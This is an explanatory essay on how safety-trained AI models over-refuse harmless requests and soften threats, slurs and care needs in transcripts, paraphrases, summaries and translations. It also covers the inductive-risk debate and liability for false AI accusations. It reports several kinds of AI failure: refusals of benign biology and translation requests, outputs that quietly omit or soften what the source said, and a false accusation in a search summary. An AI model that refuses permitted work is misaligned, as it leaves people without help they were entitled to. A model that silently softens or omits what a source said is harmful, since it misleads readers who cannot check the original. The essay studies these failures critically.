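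Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, followed individual models through safety training and found that as the models refused more harmful prompts, they also refused more harmless prompts that looked harmful. They trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. After training, the two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts but refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. They attribute this to a model initially treating the two kinds of prompt as similar, so that learning to refuse one kind makes it more likely to refuse the other.

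They then added an earlier training stage that taught the models to tell the two kinds apart. The share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose from 34% to 71%, while its safety score fell only from 95% to 94%. For Llama-3-8B, the share rose from 59% to 85% and the safety score fell from 93% to 91%. Llama also lost a few points on some knowledge tests. Changing only how strict a model is creates a trade-off, but training it to tell the two kinds apart better can make that trade-off much less severe.

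### Refusals of biology requests

The audit covered fairly old, mostly small models. Weidener and colleagues tested 19 newer ones in May 2026, including leading commercial models, on requests for help with computational protein design. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. Each set asked for the same kind of work on three targets:

- Benign prompts involved a human protein with no biosecurity flags.
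- Borderline prompts involved a protein from a pathogen that needs high-level containment or is on a World Health Organization priority list.
- Dual-use prompts involved a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens.

Each model answered every prompt five times. The researchers measured how well a model told the targets apart using Youden's J, here the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that openly sought to increase harm, which any well-behaved model should refuse.

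| Model | All refusals | Benign | Dual-use | Youden's J | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96.0% |
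| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 1.3% |

Kimi had the highest refusal rate of all 19 models, but it treated human proteins and dangerous toxins almost alike. Grok had the best J, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate.

J can misrank models too, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, even though these prompts describe legitimate research. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, could be part of an antidote. Gemini refused few of the dual-use prompts and gave partial, hedged help with 64% of them, but it refused nearly all the openly harmful prompts. Its J rises from 0.13 to 0.92 if the openly harmful prompts replace the dual-use ones in the calculation.

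J also gives both errors equal weight. Suppose benign and dual-use requests are equally common and every dual-use request is harmful. If each error has a weight of 1, Grok's error score per pair of requests is 0.213 (0.03 for refusing benign requests plus 0.183 for helping with harmful ones), compared with 0.333 for Opus 4.6. If helping with a harmful request has a weight of 2, Grok's score rises to 0.396 and Opus 4.6 becomes the better choice. On these two sets of prompts, Opus 4.7 does not beat Opus 4.6 under any weighting, because both refused every dual-use prompt and Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign ones.

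These rates describe a company's service and not necessarily the model alone. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models (99.8%) cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues see as a sign that the refusals came from a few standard templates, perhaps in a filter around the model. The rates can also change quickly between versions, as the jump from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 shows, although Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal behavior was fairly stable within the Llama and Qwen families. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a newer flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, so the GPT-5.5 figures already describe an older model.

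### Training a model to judge its answer

Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how much the model's choice can depend on wording. They gave OpenAI's o3 two versions of the same technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance. It gave full details when the question resembled an engineering exercise and refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

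Their alternative, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each response two scores between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose full instructions for something dangerous score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety receives 0.1, while a general explanation that scores 0.7 and 1 receives 0.7. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal, so the model can receive some reward even when it must refuse.

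An answer with a severe violation gets a reward of zero, however useful it would be to innocent askers. But an answer with a milder violation that scores, for example, 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety gets 0.8, which is more than the fully safe explanation gets.

OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour to consider whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm, which corresponds to u in the earlier calculation. The safety score depends on the severity of the violation, which roughly corresponds to H. The share of malicious askers, q, does not appear, but the policy still requires a refusal if the user states a clear intention to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

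To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with each method, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and was about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful for benign and dual-use prompts, and more than a point more helpful for malicious ones on a four-point scale. Part of that last gain comes from the scale itself, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a response with general safety advice scores 2, even if it doesn't help with the task.

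GPT-5 was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though the two models differed in many other ways. On 620 prompts about biological risks, both models sometimes gave unsafe answers. A separate grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers and 42.7% of o3's.

Most of these results rely on OpenAI's own policy and automatic graders, but human reviewers who had not seen the policy broadly agreed with them. Comparing the two matched models, the reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, and 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other answer more helpful in 30%.

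Some innocent users get less help than before. GPT-5 withheld the figures in the fireworks example and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, so a professional preparing a legitimate display would have to look elsewhere. The method also hasn't prevented heavy over-refusal in every field, since GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign biology prompts. That may reflect a strict biology policy or a separate filter, and the refusal rate includes responses that redirected the user to a different task.

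### Company rules for ambiguous requests

OpenAI made safe completion the refusal style in its published rules in September 2025. The October version of those rules, the *Model Spec* (2025), tells models to follow instructions unless a request falls into a category that calls for refusal or safe completion. If two of the highest-level rules conflict, the model "should default to inaction".

Refusing to answer can also cause harm. A list of cleaning products that produce toxic gas when mixed could help a poisoner, but it mostly protects people who clean with them. The same document says that ChatGPT users should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, which supports providing the list.

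Anthropic has described a similar aim. According to Yuan and colleagues, the company said in its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, that it preferred responses that both complied with policy and were more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes the same trend in safety training research, where a growing body of work replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

Companies that all prefer helpfulness within policy can still have very different policies. In Weidener and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's models refused 43.8% of benign biology prompts and all the dual-use ones, while other companies' models refused an average of 12.9% of the benign prompts and 25.2% of the dual-use ones.

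Sometimes the uncertainty is about who the user is. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. Among other things, ChatGPT should refuse violent or sexualised role play with them and encourage them to involve trusted adults when there is a credible risk. ChatGPT also estimates users' ages, and OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* says that it defaults to "a safer experience" when it is not confident of someone's age or has incomplete information.

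The threshold rule can justify such a default. If exposing a teenager to adult content is 19 times as bad as wrongly restricting an adult, the system should apply the restrictions whenever the chance that the user is a teenager exceeds 5%. Among 1,000 users who each have a 10% chance of being teenagers, it would restrict about 900 adults to protect about 100 teenagers.

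## What a benign bias does to transcripts, translations and summaries

An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can notice the restrictions and object to them. But if software turns a threat into a greeting in a transcript, translation or summary, the reader usually has no warning of the error, because the greeting looks ordinary.

### The information a milder transcript loses

Suppose a police force uses software to transcribe 10,000 recordings, 200 of which contain a threat. A balanced system transcribes 90% of the threats correctly and writes a false threat into 1% of the other recordings. A benign-leaning system transcribes 50% of the threats correctly and writes a false threat into 0.1% of the other recordings.

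| | Balanced | Benign-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats transcribed | 180 | 100 |
| Real threats hidden (misses) | 20 | 100 |
| False threats (false alarms) | 98 | 10 |
| Harmful transcripts that are correct | 65% | 91% |
| Benign transcripts that hide a threat | 0.2% | 1.0% |

With a benign bias, a harmful transcript is more likely to be correct, but a benign transcript is five times as likely to have missed a threat. Overall accuracy is 98.8% for the balanced system and 98.9% for the biased one, so a developer who measured only accuracy would not notice either change.

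Which system is better depends on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the weighted error total is 902 for the balanced system and 188 for the benign-leaning system. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the emergency call, the totals are 2,078 and 9,910. The two systems do equally well when a false alarm is about 0.9 times as bad as a miss.

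The loss of information does not depend on the error costs. A reader who knows only that 2% of recordings contain a threat has 0.14 bits of uncertainty (entropy) about each one. The balanced transcript removes 0.095 bits of that on average, and the benign-leaning one removes 0.056, about 40% less.

A reader who knows about the bias still cannot tell which greetings are false, because the software also writes greetings when people greet each other. The error rates show that about 100 of the 9,890 benign transcripts come from recordings that contain a threat, but not which ones. The surrounding conversation may sometimes reveal a threat, for instance if the other person answers a "greeting" by begging. Otherwise, someone would have to listen to all 9,890 recordings to find the 100 threats, or about 99 recordings for each threat.

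False alarms take much less work to find than hidden threats. The balanced system produces 278 harmful transcripts, and an officer who listened to those recordings could remove the 98 false ones, leaving 180 correctly transcribed threats and 20 hidden ones. The same check on the benign-leaning system covers 110 recordings but leaves 100 threats hidden. If someone will check every harmful transcript before acting on it, listening to 168 more recordings recovers 80 more threats. This assumes that the officer can judge the audio independently of the transcript, but the experiments with the Bain call give reason to doubt that when the recording is indistinct.

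### Paraphrases that soften the original

The two systems above are invented, but researchers have measured softening in real ones. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model softens offensive text when nobody asks it to. They collected 599 expressions, with an emphasis on racist, homophobic, transphobic and misogynistic slurs, and found 23,347 sentences on the web that contained them. They told GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, to paraphrase each sentence three times, with no instruction about tone.

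Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics rated a sample of the originals and paraphrases without knowing which was which. They placed each sentence in one of four categories: formal or polite, informal, derogatory, and taboo. Only 15.6% of the taboo sentences stayed taboo after paraphrasing, and 51.6% became informal. Of the derogatory sentences, 37.9% stayed derogatory and 58.9% became informal or formal.

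Clearly more sentences moved down than up, whereas disagreement between raters alone would produce about as many moves in each direction. Disagreement could still explain some of the downward moves, since a sentence in the top category can only move down.

The model refused outright in only 232 of 70,041 cases, or about one in 300, so a developer who counted refusals would have missed nearly all of the effect. One question about HIV began by greeting the reader with a homophobic slur, which a paraphrase changed to "Hello, individual". The paraphrase kept the medical question, but anyone searching it for abusive language would have found none.

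Ferrara and colleagues suggest that safety training causes the softening. They did not test a model without such training, so the cause could also be a general tendency to replace unusual words with common ones. Paraphrasing is also a looser task than transcription or translation, because the user asks for different words. The result shows that one fairly old model softened text by default, but not how often systems meant to preserve wording do so.

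### News summaries

A summary has to leave things out, which gives a model more room to soften the original. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected summaries of 13,777 American political news articles from the AI features built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. Unlike most tests of added toxicity, their study also counted what the summaries toned down.

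| Feature of the article | Toned down, when the article had it | Added, when the article lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Negative wording | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Support for or hostility to a party | 33.0% | 1.6% |
| Ideological bias | 30.8% | 2.6% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The Edge browser toned down anger in 73% of angry articles, and the Comet browser did so in 42%. All three browsers toned down support for Republicans more often than hostility to them (41.2% of articles against 22.6%). Xia and colleagues suggest that this gap may simply reflect how articles express the two attitudes.

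The software that assigned these labels agreed with human raters 80% of the time for anger and 74% for fear. If it wrongly labels a calm article as angry and then correctly labels the summary as calm, the summary appears to have softened the article. Such errors probably inflate both columns. They are unlikely to explain the whole difference for anger, and the researchers' paired tests found significantly less anger, fear and negative wording in the summaries overall.

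A summary can use a calmer tone than its source without losing facts. Suppose an article describes residents' fury at a council that ignored a gas leak. A summary could report that residents criticised the council over the leak, which leaves out their fury but keeps the danger. If it reports only that residents "raised concerns about the council", readers won't learn about the leak either.

The study's accuracy measure could not distinguish these two summaries, because a summary can omit the leak and still have every sentence supported by the article. The study checked each summary sentence against the article and found that 82.8% were fully supported, 2.5% contradicted the article and the rest could not be verified from it.

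Some of what looks like benign bias may be a general drift toward neutral wording. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) examined summaries by several older models. For news interviews, 7.3% to 8.6% of summaries turned neutral framing negative, and only slightly more turned negative framing neutral. For Amazon product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 21.2% of summaries by Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. A developer who tested such a model only on angry or negative texts would see it soften them and could easily miss that it also tends to drop praise.

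### Summaries of care records

In care records, an omitted fact can affect how much help someone receives. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used London social workers' notes on the needs of 617 older people. A language model made a second version of each note, changing only the person's gender. Four models then summarised both versions, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the summarising model.

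Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Google's Gemma, a model of similar size, described women's needs less directly. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. One man had been in hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". When the same note was about a woman, Gemma summarized these as "subsequent health complications".

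The difference came mainly from omission rather than from Gemma inventing illnesses for men. Rickman searched the summaries from all four models for any of 54 medical terms that did not appear in the notes, and found only 18 cases out of about 1.6 million possible. Most of these summaries would therefore have passed a check for false statements.

The overall difference was modest, with about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men. The comparison also measures only unequal omission, so Llama 3 would have passed even if it concealed people's needs by leaving out the same illnesses for men and women. Gemma and Llama 3 date from 2024, so the results are more useful as a warning that similar models can behave very differently than as an estimate for current models.

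### Refusing to translate

The effect of a translator's refusal to translate a text depends on who or what receives the refusal, though refusing may seem to avoid the choice between a benign and a harmful reading.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, studied a common way to moderate posts in many languages, in which one program translates a post into English and another scores the translation for toxicity. In 13 of 16 languages, this method beat the best available detectors for the original language when those detectors had not been trained on similar posts. But Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose chat model, sometimes refused to translate toxic posts when it was used as the translator.

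A refusal such as "I can't help with that" contains nothing toxic, so the second program would probably score the post as harmless. The translator's refusal keeps toxic text out of its own output but causes the moderation system to miss a toxic post.

The researchers trained the same model further on translation examples, and refusals fell in all 17 languages they tested. Human annotators checked a sample of the texts the model had originally refused and found that the retrained model had translated every one. Toxicity detection improved in 11 of the 17 languages, mainly those with plenty of training text.

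Fewer refusals probably explain part of that improvement, but the experiment cannot show how much, because the extra training also changed the translations in other ways. In six languages, detection did not improve even though refusals fell. The automatic count of refusals was also unreliable for some languages. A human check found that all the German and Thai cases were real refusals, but only 40% of the Levantine Arabic ones were.

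Whether a translation system refuses a sentence can depend on the target language. In *MultiSlav*, Kot, Koszowski and colleagues (2025) translated 997 standard test sentences in every direction between English, Czech, Polish, Slovak and Slovene. In March 2024, GPT-3.5 returned an empty reply for 109 translations (0.55%) and Google's PaLM-2 for 23 (0.12%). All the blocked sentences touched on subjects such as drugs, explosives, killing or sex. One English sentence about an apartment exploding was translated correctly into Polish but triggered the filter when the target language was Czech. Google Translate skipped none of the controversial sentences.

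Both language models are obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The Czech example still shows why a developer has to test each language pair separately. An empty reply at least leaves a gap that readers can see, unless a later program deletes blank lines first.

Safety tests can also encourage refusals of this kind. One of the supposedly harmful prompts in Huang, Hu and colleagues' *Safety Tax* (2025) asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. The correct answer carries the labels "hate speech" and "offensive language". Training a model to avoid answers with such labels could teach it not to translate offensive words, even for a court or a moderator who needs to know what someone wrote.

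### Who bears the loss

The Palestinian worker knew that the translation was wrong as soon as officers asked him about it. Someone who reports a threat through a translator may never find out that the translation was too mild, because they can't read the other language. If an asylum applicant says that soldiers promised to kill her son, and the translation says that soldiers "caused problems for the family", she can't correct the sentence, and the official has no reason to ask about it.

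The same system does more harm to people who face more threats. If 20% of the recordings contained a threat instead of 2%, as might happen on a helpline for domestic abuse, 11% of the benign-leaning system's benign transcripts would be missing a threat, compared with 2.5% for the balanced system. A system that a developer tested on ordinary calls could therefore fail far more often on the calls where a miss matters most.

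The studies above leave out many of these people. None tested interpreting in courts or asylum interviews, or software that writes medical notes from a conversation. Rickman excluded notes that mentioned domestic violence, because changing the person's gender would have changed the situation. That was a sound decision for measuring gender bias, but the results don't show whether the models soften reports of abuse.

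*LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ran two versions of Whisper on unsafe dialogue spoken by synthetic voices and found noticeably higher word error rates for self-harm than for most other categories. This fits the psychiatric finding that speech recognition missed about one in five depression-related terms. But a word error rate counts every wrong word equally, so it can't show whether the errors made the speech sound less serious. Real callers in distress may also be harder to transcribe than synthetic voices.

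A benign bias can also harm speakers of some dialects, because filters may treat their ordinary speech as offensive. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues found that methods for making language models less toxic also made them worse at handling African American English and text that mentioned minority groups. The methods relied on toxicity data in which harmless features of the dialect happened to occur alongside offensive language. In the same year, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that reducing toxicity lowered a model's coverage of marginalised groups' dialects.

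Those experiments involved models that generate text, but a transcription model could have a similar problem. If a developer lowers the probability the model assigns to dialect words, it will more often replace them with similar-sounding standard words. The transcript may then lose a harmless joke or a real threat.

Toxicity remained hard to recognise across languages in later work. The detector in *Omnilingual MT* is designed for more than 1,600 languages, but the researchers had labelled data to test it in only 30. Given one toxic and one harmless sentence, it would score the toxic one higher about 97% of the time in its best language and 66% in its worst, compared with 50% for guessing. English and Spanish together supplied about two fifths of the training examples, which the researchers warn may bias the detector toward Western ideas of what is toxic.

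Some developers now try to preserve offensive language. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) describes a method for Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, in which people review the translations to keep harmful expressions that depend on local culture. Its developers found that indirect or context-dependent toxicity was still hard to detect and could disappear in translation. They also wanted a wider range of annotators, since someone who doesn't know an expression can't tell whether a translation has softened it.

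### When softening is what the reader wants

Many readers would choose a milder version. A parent may not want an offensive word in a children's caption even if a character says it, and Xia and colleagues note that negative reporting can lower people's well-being and drive them away from the news. But journalists' tone also indicates how urgent or important an event is, so even these readers lose information when a summary is calmer than the original.

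The case for softening children's captions is strong. The taboo words that Ramesh and colleagues had people check were all transcription errors, so replacing them with the right words would make the captions milder and more faithful. The benign-leaning system in the first table would also be the better choice for these videos, because false alarms do much more harm than misses there.

This does not justify softening every output of the same transcriber. A video service can produce the most faithful transcript it can, then make a milder version for children and label it as softened. A moderator or a deaf adult can still read the first version. Combining the two steps would hide whether a changed word was a transcription error or a deliberate substitution, and would leave nobody with the original wording.

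The label matters because people may copy captions into other documents. A school might put a softened caption in a report about a bullying video, and readers would take it for a quotation. Keeping the faithful version has drawbacks, since a company must store offensive or private material and control who can see it. A company that doesn't keep it can at least say that its captions are edited.

### Counting added and removed harm separately

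Most translation tests count only the harm that a translation adds. *Omnilingual MT* distinguishes added toxicity from deleted toxicity but measures only added toxicity, on the grounds that it is the greater problem. Costa-jussà and colleagues' test sentences contained no insults, so a system that deleted every threat could still get a perfect score.

Comparing the total amount of harmful language before and after doesn't solve this. In the police example, a system that left out 100 of the 200 real threats and added 100 false ones would still produce 200 threatening transcripts. That total would match the recordings, but half of those transcripts would be wrong.

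A better test keeps the two errors apart:

1. People who know the language or dialect mark every threat, insult, report of abuse or other harmful item in a set of sources. The set also includes harmless sources in similar wording.
2. The system transcribes, translates or summarises all of them.
3. Other people compare each output with its source. They mark each harmful item as kept, softened or removed, and note any harmful item that the system added. They record gaps and refusals separately.
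4. The developer reports the share of harmful items that the system softened or removed, and the share of harmless sources to which it added harm.

For summaries, people also have to decide in the first step which items are important enough to include, since leaving out a minor insult may be good editing. They should decide this before they see the summary, or they may excuse whatever it omits.

In Xia and colleagues' results, summaries toned down fear in 21.2% of fearful articles and added it to 11.7% of the others. These percentages have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other is misleading. If fewer than about 36% of the articles had expressed fear, more summaries would have added fear than toned it down.

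The set needs many harmful sources. A random sample of 1,000 police recordings would contain only about 20 threats. If the system missed 2 of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. If it missed 40 of 400 threats, the range would narrow to about 7% to 13%.

Automatic tools can help with the comparison, but they may report differences that don't exist. If the list of offensive words for the source language is more complete than the list for the target language, a faithful translation can look milder than its source. Running the same lists on faithful human translations would measure this effect. A developer could reverse MinTox's check of the source to flag clean translations of offensive sentences, but uneven lists could also cause it to flag faithful translations by mistake.

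Evidence from small language models suggests that such models cannot yet safely replace human raters here. When Ferrara and colleagues asked six open models to sort the sentences into the four categories, the best agreed with the experts only 52% of the time. Several tended to give a paraphrase the same category as its original, so they would have missed much of the softening that people saw. Larger models may do better, but a developer should compare their ratings with human ones before relying on them.

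A tester could use Rickman's paired method to compare groups of speakers, by having speakers of several dialects report the same threat in their own words and measuring how often the system softens each group's reports. The measuring tool also needs checking. Rickman rejected one sentiment program because it scored the original notes differently when only the gender changed, and scores from the two programs that passed were barely correlated (0.09). A tester who scored dialect speech with a biased tool could mistake the tool's errors for the transcriber's, or miss softening by the transcriber.

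## Who should set the costs and who should apply them

A developer can measure how often a transcription system misses real threats and adds false ones, but those rates do not determine how many false threats are worth accepting to recover one real one. Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether the person who assesses the evidence or the person who acts on it should make that kind of judgment.

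### The debate on inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Carl Hempel coined the term in 1965, as Douglas recounts in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Hempel listed the same four outcomes that a cost matrix does: accepting a true claim, rejecting a false one, accepting a false one and rejecting a true one. He argued that a rule for accepting claims has no clear meaning until somebody assigns a value to each outcome.

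Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments as part of their work. Evidence never makes a claim certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) retells Rudner's example that we should want stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

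Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a claim is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to others. He imagined a polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate a child has to be surer of its safety than a vet who wants to vaccinate a monkey. If a scientist declares the vaccine safe, that may be good enough for the vet but not for the doctor. If the scientist gives a probability, each of them can apply their own threshold.

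Douglas has two answers to this position. First, people treat scientists' statements as authoritative and act on them, so scientists share the ordinary responsibility to consider what will happen if they are wrong. Second, scientists take risks long before they report a probability, when they choose a method, decide how to record doubtful observations and pick background assumptions. In a cancer study, for example, somebody has to decide whether to record a doubtful growth as malignant, and a regulator who receives only the final probability can't undo that decision.

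Douglas does not allow values to count as evidence. A chemical's potential harm is a reason to restrict it on weaker evidence, but it does not make the chemical more likely to be harmful. Likewise, the harm of wrongly printing "porn" is a reason to require a higher probability before printing it, but it is not evidence that the speaker said "corn".

The argument also applies to machine learning, because a developer has to choose a loss function before training a classifier. The data cannot show whether missing a cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and weighting both errors equally is also a judgment about their costs. The X-ray experiments suggest that the developer can make this judgment after training, but somebody still has to make it before the system issues a diagnosis.

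In *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) defend setting thresholds without regard to social values. Their opponents say that such thresholds are arbitrary, since evidence alone cannot explain why 95% should be enough and 94% should not. Uygun Tunc and Tunc reply that anyone who accepts claims without certainty faces this problem, and that social values do not solve it. On their view, a conclusion is justified if it comes from a reliable procedure, so scientists should aim to control errors over the long run and across the research community.

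They have a point about arbitrariness, since nobody can say why a false alarm should count as nine times as bad as a miss instead of eight. But Douglas notes that moving the threshold of a given test lowers one of its two error rates only by raising the other. A threshold that minimises the total number of errors treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so it would be a poor choice for an emergency call.

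Their position is more persuasive for a record that many people will consult. If each transcription company adjusted its transcripts to its own view of which errors do more harm, a court with two different transcripts of one call could not tell whether the companies disagreed about what was said or about the harm.

### One transcript, several readers

Jeffrey's division of labour suits a transcript that several kinds of reader use, because a dispatcher and a researcher counting armed incidents can apply different thresholds to the same probability.

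Sometimes the software cannot report the probability. A live subtitle has room for one word, and a synthetic voice cannot speak two translations at once. Even when the probability is shown, a reader may be unable to use it. The experiments with the Bain call suggest that some people would believe the alarming phrase whatever probability appeared beside it. In these cases somebody has to choose a word for the reader, so Rudner's argument applies.

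A company can still postpone the choice by storing the model's probabilities and setting a separate threshold for each display. The dispatcher's screen could show "gun" whenever its probability exceeds 1%, while the archive could show it only above 50%. The company could also record who chose each threshold and why.

Storing the probabilities does not address Douglas's point about earlier decisions. Suppose the people who transcribed the training recordings wrote "gum" whenever they were unsure. Suppose also that in 100 similar recordings, 20 callers said "gun", but the transcribers wrote it for only 10. A model that learns from these transcripts will put the probability of "gun" at about 0.10 instead of 0.20. The dispatcher can't tell from that figure that the transcribers favored the benign word, so the provider should disclose how the transcribers handled doubtful words.

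Kaivanto and Steel show how to work backwards from a threshold to the costs that would justify it. They use signal detection theory, a method for choosing a cut-off on a measurement that separates two groups imperfectly. Suppose a captioning system prints the harmful word only if the sound fits it at least L times as well as the benign word. That cut-off is the best one if

cost ratio = L × (share of clips with the harmful word / share with the benign word)

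If L is 9 and half of the doubtful clips contain the harmful word, the implied cost ratio is 9, meaning that a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. If only 2% of them do, the ratio is 9 × 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.18, so the same cut-off implies that a miss is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. A company that moves the system to a different kind of video can therefore reverse which error is implied to be worse without changing a setting.

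The calculation gives an outsider a specific figure to question. It does not show what anyone intended, because people also choose cut-offs out of habit or convenience.

### Costs for a model with many uses

The costs of errors are harder to estimate for a general-purpose model. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the range of uses "precludes credible identification of misclassification costs". Kaivanto is writing about regulators, who can err by blocking a useful technology or by allowing a harmful one. When neither error is clearly much worse, Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring. A regulator can do this in a sandbox, a trial of limited length and scale in which the costs become clearer. A trial of a general-purpose model would reveal little about uses outside the trial.

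The provider of a speech recogniser has the same difficulty, because its customers include cartoon channels and emergency services. But it does not have to choose one cost ratio for all of them, because an organisation that deploys the model, such as a dispatch centre, can set the costs for its own use, much as Jeffrey's doctor and vet could set their own thresholds. This reply seems right to me for specialised uses, although it depends on the provider supplying probabilities or an adjustable threshold, not only a finished transcript.

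The reply works less well for consumer products, where the provider and the deployer are often the same company. Such a company, like Facebook with its translator, has to choose a default without knowing who is reading. It could make the default less risky by showing the original text and warning readers when an apparent threat may be a mistranslation.

A deployer may also ignore costs that fall on other people. Suppose a prison uses software to detect threats in prisoners' phone calls. It assigns a cost of 20 to a missed threat and 1 to a false alarm, counting only the officer's time, so it acts when the probability of a threat is above 1/21, or about 5%. If a wrongly accused prisoner also loses visits, and this raises the full cost of a false alarm to 10, the threshold should be 10/30, or about 33%. The prison should not set the costs alone, even though it has the information to do so.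 It could consult prisoners' representatives and the people whom threats might endanger, then publish the ratio so that others can challenge it.

### Rules for interpreters and judges

Court interpreters work under a strict version of Jeffrey's division of labour. Codes of conduct in the United States generally require them to interpret everything a witness says, including obscenities, without adding to it or softening it. An interpreter who thinks a threat will hurt the defendant's case must still interpret it, because the judge and jury decide what follows from it.

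The rule is easier for a courtroom interpreter to follow than for software. An interpreter who can't tell which of two words a witness used can ask the witness to repeat it. Software that transcribes an old recording can't ask, so a duty to be faithful does not determine which word it should print when it is unsure. The duty does rule out changing a word the software has recognised.

Under the innocent-construction rule in Illinois defamation law, a statement is not defamatory per se if it has a reasonable innocent meaning. A statement is defamatory per se when it is so plainly damaging that the claimant need not prove a loss. The state's supreme court first expressly approved the rule in 1962. The Illinois Appellate Court conceded in *Vee See Construction Co. v. Jensen & Halstead, Ltd* (1979) that the rule was a minority position. In 1982 the supreme court specified that the innocent reading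 had to be reasonable. The court later declined to abandon the rule, but in the same case it revived a complaint that the lower courts had dismissed under it.

The Business Litigators' *Innocent Construction Defense* explains that if an innocent reading and a defamatory one are both reasonable, judges adopt the innocent one without weighing the two against each other. Even if 80% of readers would take a sentence as an accusation, judges should still adopt the harmless reading if the other 20% would reasonably take it that way. The rule therefore resembles the strong form of the question, except that the benign reading must be reasonable.

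It offers little support for softening a transcript. The judge has the exact words and favors the harmless reading only when deciding whether the speaker must answer for them in court. Everyone else can still read what the speaker wrote. A police force could similarly keep the most faithful transcript it can and require strong evidence before arresting anyone.

### What a false accusation can cost a provider

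Courts have begun to decide who is liable when an AI system makes a false accusation. In Munich, a publishing house and its subsidiary sued Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with Google's search results. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the publisher's name. The overview for that search answered "Yes" and described subscription traps and other dubious practices. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and none of the linked pages made that connection.

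The regional court, LG München I (2026), held that the overview was Google's own statement because Google alone could influence the AI and its algorithms. It prohibited most of the claims the publishers had challenged, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judgment, which reached the news on 12 June, is dated 28 May 2026, and *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) gives the same date. It is an interim injunction, and Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026).

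Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI answers blindly. The court replied that users' ability to check does not excuse a false statement, and that nothing in the overview suggested it could be read differently or might be unreliable. The court did not say that a warning would have protected Google.

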